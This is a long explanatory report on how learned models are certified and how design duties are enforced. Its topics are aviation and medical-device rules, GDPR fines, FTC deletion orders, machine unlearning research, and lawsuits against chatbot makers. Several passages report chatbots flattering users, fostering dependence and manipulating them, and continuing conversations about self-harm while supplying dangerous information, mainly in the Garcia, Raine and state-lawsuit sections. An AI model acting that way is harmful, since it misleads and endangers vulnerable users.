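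The industry standard is late as well. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Its first issue covers only supervised learning and models that stop learning before deployment. On aircraft, it is also limited to level C and below. A ballot that ended in April 2025 still drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

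Aviation has therefore taken longer over its standard than the AI Act's committee took to produce its first, even though aviation chose an easier problem. But aviation's drafts are ahead in content, and specify what a company must show about its data, objective and tests. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

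### Approving retraining in advance

Aviation's rule is to freeze a model so that it can't change. This would work poorly in medicine, where a device can improve as hospitals collect more data. Under the FDA's usual rules, a maker needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining often could.

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a medical device and planned changes to it at the same time. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan". FDA (2024) recommends that the plan describe the modifications and their likely effects, and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them. The current version of the guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, August 2025). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow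 it without a new application (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The FDA gives the example of a hypothetical alarm for intensive care. The software reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on data from more patients so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

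A plan for this alarm might look as follows (the figures are invented):

| Part of the plan | What the maker commits to |
| --- | --- |
| What may change | The model's weights, but not its inputs, its users or its purpose |
| Training data | New recordings from at least ten hospitals, labelled by two doctors |
| Test data | 1,000 emergencies from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Required performance | Fewer false alarms than before, and 95% confidence that it detects at least 88% of emergencies |
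| If it fails | Keep the old version |

Suppose the retrained model detects 905 of the 1,000 emergencies. The 95% confidence interval runs from 88.7% to 92.3%, so the maker may release the update if it also gives fewer false alarms. If it detects only 890, the interval starts at 87.1%, and the old version stays in use. The minimum is the same for every update, so a series of small declines can't take the alarm below it.

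In the FDA's example, the maker also discovers that a retrained model can predict instability 15 minutes before it occurs. Predictions would be useful, but the plan doesn't cover them, so the maker needs a new authorisation. Doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm, and nobody has tested the effects of that change.

This rule is more practical than a general test of whether a modification is "substantial", because the maker and the regulator settle the question before the change. It works only if the maker can describe the change in advance. The UK's medicines regulator tried out such plans in its AI Airlock programme and concluded that it needs to publish guidance on the limits of what they may include, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

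### How good is the original evidence?

A plan to protect a device's original performance is of little use if nobody measured that performance well. In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the public summaries reported only retrospective studies, which use data hospitals had already collected. Among the devices with a reported sample size, the median was 300 patients.

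If 30 of those 300 patients have the disease and the device finds 27 of them, its measured detection rate is 90%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 73% to 98%, so a promise to maintain this performance would commit the maker to very little.

A larger study in 2024, by Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, covered 521 authorised devices. It found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%) and randomised trials for only 22. Some makers may have given the FDA data they never published, but outside doctors can't check it. A retrospective test can be adequate for software that only measures something in a scan. The FDA's procedure for changes is more precise than the AI Act's, but a regulator's approval doesn't guarantee thorough testing.

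### Cars

Car makers already had two standards for conventional systems. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a short circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. Most failures of a learned model are of the second kind.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. The maker derives safety requirements for the learned component from the dangers to the whole vehicle, sets requirements for the data, and writes a structured argument that the evidence is sufficient. The maker must also monitor the component after release. The document is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. It sets no minimum performance level for detecting pedestrians.

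Roads are also much harder to describe than the approach to a runway. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, so no regulator approves a car before sale. An American maker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 may therefore write a careful safety argument that no outsider reads until after a crash.

### Which of these conditions hold for a chatbot?

These industries got further because their learned models are unusually easy to specify. The uses in Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, include spotting other aircraft and finding debris on a runway. A general-purpose chatbot is very different:

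| Condition | Runway detector | General-purpose chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow use | Finds runways | Answers almost any request |
| Stated operating conditions | Ranges for distance, light and weather | Any text a user can type |
| Measurable failure | Distance from the true position | Clear for a leaked record, disputed for flattery |
| Approval before release | Yes | Not in the EU or US; China requires a filing |

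Governments could change the last row, as China's filing system shows. Researchers can improve the third row by agreeing on tests. The first two rows are harder to change, because limiting a chatbot to a narrow use and a short list of permitted inputs would make it a different product. Unless the conditions of use are stated, a developer can't show that its data or tests cover them, and approval would have little basis.

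A company that builds a product on a general model can narrow the model's use, as the clinic does when it drafts letters to patients. Under EASA's rules for reusing someone else's model, the company still has to compare the conditions the model was made for with the new ones, and identify and deactivate the functions it won't use. If the supplier's documents don't show that the training met EASA's objectives, the company has to show this itself.

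The clinic can't do much of that. The model uses the same weights to draft a letter about a change of medication, write poems and give legal advice, and nobody knows how to confidently switch off only the abilities the clinic doesn't need. The clinic also doesn't have the pretraining data. It can at least insist on a fixed version of the model, so that it uses the same system it tested, and limit the inputs to a patient's record and a choice of letter.

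In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. EASA also warns that people may trust such systems too much, and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

Suppose the model gets the dose wrong in 1% of letters. If a doctor catches 90% of these mistakes, one letter in 1,000 still goes out with the wrong dose. If the doctor gets used to correct letters, starts to skim and catches only half of the mistakes, that rises to one in 200. Ordinary software that compares every dose in the letter with the prescription would be a better check, and the clinic's engineers could trace each line of its code to a requirement.

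## What happens when a design duty is broken?

European privacy regulators have issued a few decisions about AI chatbots, but none appears to find that a company broke the GDPR's design duty when it trained a model. The decisions concern missing age checks, unclear privacy notices and the legal basis for using people's data. A court has annulled the largest fine. US regulators have made companies delete models, but only ones built for a narrow purpose. Families and state governments in the United States are now suing to hold companies liable for how they designed their chatbots.

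### Italy's two fines

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante found that OpenAI trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis, informed people poorly, failed to report a data breach properly, and had no age checks.

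Only the finding about legal basis concerned training, and it addressed whether OpenAI could use the data at all. The Garante could have made the same finding against a company that removed every duplicate and trained with differential privacy, because neither measure provides a legal basis.

The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. It ruled on only one of OpenAI's ten objections, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI gained its first recognised EU establishment, in Ireland, in February 2024. The court held that the Garante had therefore lost its competence by the time it decided the case nine months later.

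Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If they are right, no regulator can now punish the breaches at ChatGPT's launch. They point out that a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat any fines from those authorities by setting up an EU establishment before they decide.

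The other fine related more closely to the design duty. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for several breaches, including one of Article 25(1), according to the EDPB's summary. Luka has challenged the decision in court.

The design breach was in the sign-up process. Luka claimed to exclude minors, but it asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and it didn't block those who said they were under 18. Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) also describes faults in the checks Luka added later. A child could register with a false date of birth, change it to the real one and keep the account, which engineers can fix with ordinary code.

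Luka argued in the proceedings that it had built data protection into its service. It had also used customers' reactions to improve its language model. Users could mark a reply with labels such as "love", "funny" or "meaningless", and Luka combined these reactions with pieces of conversation after removing names and other identifiers. Training a companion on lonely users' reactions is an obvious subject for a design duty, because training on user ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. The Garante found that Luka had not told users the legal basis for this training, but left the question of whether the training was lawful to a separate investigation.

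The decision could still matter for training because the Garante accepted that no common standard guaranteed reliable age checks, but held that Luka still had to have some. A regulator might likewise reject delayed European standards as an excuse for training a model carelessly.

### Ireland's agreements

Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees many large technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September without a ruling on the training.

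Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause its plan to train on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It went ahead almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, measures to remove identifying details, and filters on the model's outputs. A German consumer group tried to stop the training, but a Cologne court refused an injunction in May 2025.

The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that such interventions change products even when they end without a fine. For example, the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. This is a good reason to act early. But other developers can't learn from Meta's concessions how much filtering is enough, because no regulator had to decide whether Meta's filtering met Article 25.

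| Case | Subject | Finding about how the company trained its model | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Italy | Legal basis, notices, breach report, age checks | None, apart from the missing legal basis | €15 million fine, annulled |
| Luka, Italy | Legal basis, notices, age checks | None; separate investigation | €5 million fine, under challenge |
| X, Ireland | Use of public posts for training | None | X stopped using the posts |
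| Meta, Ireland | Use of public posts for training | None | Meta paused, then resumed with more safeguards |

In February 2026 the DPC opened an inquiry into X over the Grok image scandal and named Article 25 among the provisions it would examine. The inquiry could finally produce a decision on what the design duty requires of a generative model.

The GDPR also gives regulators a reason to look for other breaches. The maximum fine for breaking Article 25 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This doubles to €20 million or 4% for breaking the basic principles or processing data without a legal basis. A missing legal basis is also usually easier to prove than a poor training method.

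### Ordering a company to delete a model

A fine alone doesn't take a model out of use, so the EDPB lists stronger measures for models that a company trained unlawfully. A regulator can order the company to delete the data it used unlawfully. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate. The regulator should consider how serious the breach was, how much personal data the company used, the risks to people, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider that the company could retrain the model.

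The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used deletion in practice:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Other sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everalbum, a photo app (2021) | It misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Face recognition models and algorithms built with users' photos | No fine |
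| WW and Kurbo, a diet app for children (2022) | They collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | Algorithms derived from the children's data | $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | Its face recognition wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and it lacked reasonable safeguards | Customers' images, and the models and algorithms derived from them | Five-year ban on face recognition for surveillance |

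The Rite Aid case comes closest to a breach of a design duty, because the FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The other two were mainly about consent and deception. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could force a company to carry out deletion.

Deletion is a sensible sanction when the unlawful data made the model possible, since otherwise the company keeps what it gained. Everalbum could lose its face recognition models without much harm to anyone else. Deleting a general-purpose language model because of one group's data would also affect hundreds of millions of users, including hospitals and schools. A regulator could probably justify that under the EDPB's proportionality test only if the breach were very serious.

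A regulator could order the company to delete only the training data at issue, but deleting those files doesn't change the model's weights. To remove the data's influence, the company would have to retrain the model without it or try to remove that influence from the existing weights.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on specific data. The only way to be sure of this is to retrain the model without that data. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, shows how to retrain with less computation by planning for it before the original training.

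Suppose the clinic divides its letters into 20 groups, or shards, and puts all of a patient's letters in the same one. It trains a separate model on each shard and combines their predictions. If a patient asks for deletion, the clinic retrains only the model trained on that patient's letters, which takes about 5% of the original computing power. It can reduce this further by storing copies of each model during training and restarting from the last copy made before that patient's letters were used.

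The savings shrink when many people ask at once. If k requests come from patients in random shards, the clinic has to retrain on average a share of

1 − (1 − 1/20)^k

of its models. For 20 requests this is 64%, and for 100 it is more than 99%. In the researchers' own tests, the method made deletion 4.6 times faster on a dataset of shopping records but only 1.4 times faster on a large collection of images.

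This approach works well because the new model hasn't seen the deleted letters. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it worse, and the clinic has to run all 20. Few developers of large language models would accept those drawbacks. A regulator also can't impose this approach after a breach, because the company has to divide the data before training. Even for the clinic, it removes nothing the model learned in pretraining.

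Approximate methods change the existing weights instead. The usual aim is to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted data while keeping its other abilities. In simplified form, the new training objective is to minimise

L_keep − λ · L_forget

where the two terms are the prediction errors on the data to keep and to forget. As with a penalty for flattery, a small λ may leave the unwanted information in place and a large one can damage everything else.

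Researchers judge unlearning by comparing the resulting model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Retraining a commercial model for this comparison would be expensive, and unlearning is meant to avoid retraining, so they run smaller experiments. For *TOFU* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. A model could learn about these authors only from the researchers' own training data, so they trained one model on all the authors and another on all except those the first was supposed to forget. None of the basic unlearning methods they tested made the first model behave like the second.

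Unlearning can also raise a model's error too far. Suppose the clinic's model has a prediction error of 0.9 on a patient's letter, and a model that never saw the letter has an error of 2.1. If unlearning raises the clinic's model's error to 6, the model no longer recites the letter, but the unusually high error reveals that the letter was once in the data. Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books for *MUSE* (2024). Most reduced memorisation to some degree, but only one avoided seriously leaking which texts the model had trained on.

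### Does the removed knowledge come back?

Developers often compress a model before release by storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects models that have undergone unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after strong compression, even though nobody had attacked them or shown them the deleted material again.

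Ordinary further training can have a similar effect. In 2025, Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues studied image classifiers whose accuracy on pictures they were meant to forget had fallen to about 50%. They reported that more training on only the pictures the classifiers were meant to remember brought that accuracy back to nearly 100%. A model retrained without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%. This is strong evidence that the first models still contained the information, though language models may behave differently.

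Other results are more encouraging. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce W. Lee and colleagues trained a fresh model to imitate one that had gone through unlearning. The new model learned the visible behaviour but picked up much less of what remained hidden in the old one. At its strongest setting, a version of the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing power. That is a useful saving, but still a lot of computing for a large developer that gets deletion requests every week. Rathi and Radford's filtering proved much harder to undo than a leading unlearning method, which is another reason to keep data out from the start.

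A regulator that accepts unlearning as a remedy should require tests when the company finishes unlearning, and again after compression and after harmless fine-tuning. Otherwise, a company could report a successful deletion and then undo it in its next routine update.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argued more broadly that policymakers often confuse removing data from a model with preventing certain outputs, and that neither achieves the other. This objection would apply even to a perfect unlearning method. If the clinic deletes a woman's letters and retrains its model, the model may still infer her illness from letters about her daughter. If the clinic adds a filter that blocks her name, her letters still influence the weights. Neither measure stops the model from using information about her that a user pastes in.

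The law often requires reasonable measures, not perfect forgetting. If a person complains that a chatbot gives out their home address, a filter may be enough. But the regulator has to decide which result it wants before it can tell whether the company has achieved it, and an order simply to "unlearn" someone's data doesn't specify that result.

### What counts as a defective design?

Victims of a badly designed product can also sue for damages. American courts distinguish a manufacturing defect, where one item differs from its design, from a design defect, where the design makes every item too dangerous. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, the plaintiff must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. For example, someone who loses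 a finger to a saw might point to a $10 blade guard that doesn't make the saw harder to use.

States differ on whether plaintiffs must show that an alternative design was possible. Florida's Supreme Court refused to require this in 2015, and lets plaintiffs argue that a product was more dangerous than ordinary consumers expect. California also allows that argument. Alternatively, plaintiffs there can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Even in these states, showing an alternative design makes a plaintiff's case much more convincing.

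If a product lacks an age check, plaintiffs can fairly easily propose adding one as an alternative design. Proposing an alternative to a training choice is harder, because plaintiffs usually can't train a second model to show how it would have behaved. They could instead point to an earlier version of the model, a competitor's model, or a safeguard that the company already uses for other requests.

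An expert could then replay the victim's conversation on both the original model and the earlier version. If the original model gave a dangerous reply in 30% of trials and the earlier version did so in 2%, that would be good evidence that a safer design was possible. The maker could answer that the earlier version was worse at other things, or that the conversation would have gone differently from the start. The expert would also need access to the earlier version, which the maker may have withdrawn.

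### Garcia and Raine

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that Character Technologies had designed its characters to seem human and released them to children without adequate protection. She also alleged that its training data included toxic and sexually explicit conversations. The company argued that the chatbot was a service, not a product, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output.

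In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas it expressed, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Character Technologies later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the two companies and the family agreed to settle.

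The settlement leaves open the difficult question of whether a claim about training concerns the product or its expression. An age check is clearly part of the app, but training affects a chatbot mostly by changing what it says, so a company can describe almost any claim about training as a claim about expression.

Matthew and Maria Raine's suit against OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, contains more detail about training. Their 16-year-old son Adam had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months before he died. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to encourage psychological dependence and rushed its safety tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. By contrast, the family says, ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text. If they can prove that, they can point to an alternative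 design that OpenAI was already using.

The plaintiffs later also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its written rules for the model. They said OpenAI had originally instructed the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, but later instructed it to stay in the conversation. The plaintiffs are therefore treating a behaviour specification as a design document, like an engineer's drawing of a saw.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he broke OpenAI's terms by getting around safeguards. A court would also have to weigh a possible benefit of the newer rules, since a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave a suicidal person alone. But ChatGPT could have stopped giving dangerous information and kept talking, which looks better than a complete refusal.

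Many similar suits have followed. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven suits filed in November 2025 that allege OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic. A California court is now handling many of the private cases against OpenAI together.

### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for strict liability, negligence and unfair practices, among other claims. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and cut months of safety testing to one week. The complaint also describes sycophancy as one of the model's defaults. These allegations are about the process before release, so they resemble a breach of a design-stage duty more than most of the European cases do.

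Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October, with a different main charge. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI wanted to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also allege that it released models without enough testing and collected children's data without proper consent.

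These suits don't depend mainly on the design-defect test. To prove deception under its consumer protection law, a state has to show that OpenAI made a misleading claim. It doesn't have to propose a better way to train the model. A deception case is probably easier to win, but a ruling that OpenAI exaggerated its product's safety wouldn't settle what a safe product is, and OpenAI could comply by changing its advertisements.

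The states are asking courts to order OpenAI to modify ChatGPT and strengthen its protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models share human values. No accepted test could demonstrate this, so a judge who granted the request would have to invent a test or leave that to experts.

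OpenAI answers that it has already built in protections for teenagers, including parental controls, reminders to take a break, and safeguards against content about self-harm and violence. It told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average doesn't describe the few who talk to it for hours, and the complaints are mostly about them. OpenAI also wants rules that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

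### Liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

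A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. The maker remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, so a company that makes a chatbot more dangerous by retraining it can't defend itself by arguing that the original version was safe.

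The Directive makes it easier to prove a case that depends on training records. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will probably count as such rules once they apply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the damage. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

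A developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It might use this defence for a model ability that nobody expected. The defence would be weak for a model that flatters users, because researchers had described sycophancy in language models by 2023.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data files. Discrimination or a breach of privacy doesn't trigger liability under it by itself. If the clinic's model reveals a patient's diagnosis, the patient would have to claim compensation under the GDPR, and the rejected job applicant would have to use discrimination law.

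New Jersey is considering an even stricter rule for chatbots. Assembly Bill A5607 would require providers to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user", and they could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in November. It would cover both general and companion chatbots, and distributors as well as developers. Breaking its specific requirements could cost $5,000 per violation. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would instead protect a company that made reasonable efforts to prevent harm.

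Liability without fault has an advantage for learned models because the state doesn't have to choose a value for λ or decide how many test questions are enough. The company, which knows most about its own model, has a reason to find the cheapest way to make it safer. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and prevents five injuries worth $1 million each in damages. A company that expects to pay for all five will buy the safeguard. If it expects only two victims to win their cases, paying them $2 million is cheaper than buying the safeguard.

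The bill could also make companies remove useful features, since a chatbot that discusses medicine will sometimes contribute to an injury even if it helps far more people. A small business that adds a chatbot to its website might face the same liability as the developer, even though the business can't retrain the model.

### What stops enforcement?

Anyone who brings a case needs the company's records. To show that a reward encouraged dependence, a regulator needs to know each term in the reward, its weight, the data behind it and the resulting model version. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 as part of an investigation into deceptive practices (*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*). But a subpoena can only obtain records that exist, and the engineers Wang and Groth interviewed often couldn't reconstruct why a model had changed. In the Replika case, Luka submitted an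 impact assessment without a clear date, so it couldn't prove that it had identified a legal basis before the Garante intervened. A legal duty to keep dated training logs would help more than another general duty to train responsibly.

Causation is harder to prove than a missing record. In most civil cases, American plaintiffs must show that the defect more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of a certain injury among its users from 2 to 3 per 100,000. It then causes a third of the injuries, but the rate would have to more than double before statistics alone could show that it probably caused any particular one. Transcripts can help in individual cases, for example by showing that a chatbot encouraged a plan that the user then followed. They are less useful when a user slowly became dependent, because the user's loneliness and the chatbot's behaviour may have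 reinforced each other.

A family that sues has to pay experts to examine a model that took a large company months to build, and a small regulator may spend years on a case and then lose it for lack of jurisdiction. Retraining may cost the company far more than the penalty. If a fine is €15 million and a clean training run costs €100 million, the company will prefer the fine unless the regulator also orders it to stop.

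Regulators have better options between the two they often seem limited to, a fine that changes little and a withdrawal that harms millions of users. Developers replace their main models frequently, so a regulator could order a company to leave the unlawful data out of its next training run, block the worst outputs in the meantime, and retire the old model by a fixed date. The company would avoid an extra training run, and the regulator would get the result that approximate unlearning can't yet guarantee. The same approach could work for a reward that encourages dependence, as long as someone tests the new model for that behaviour.
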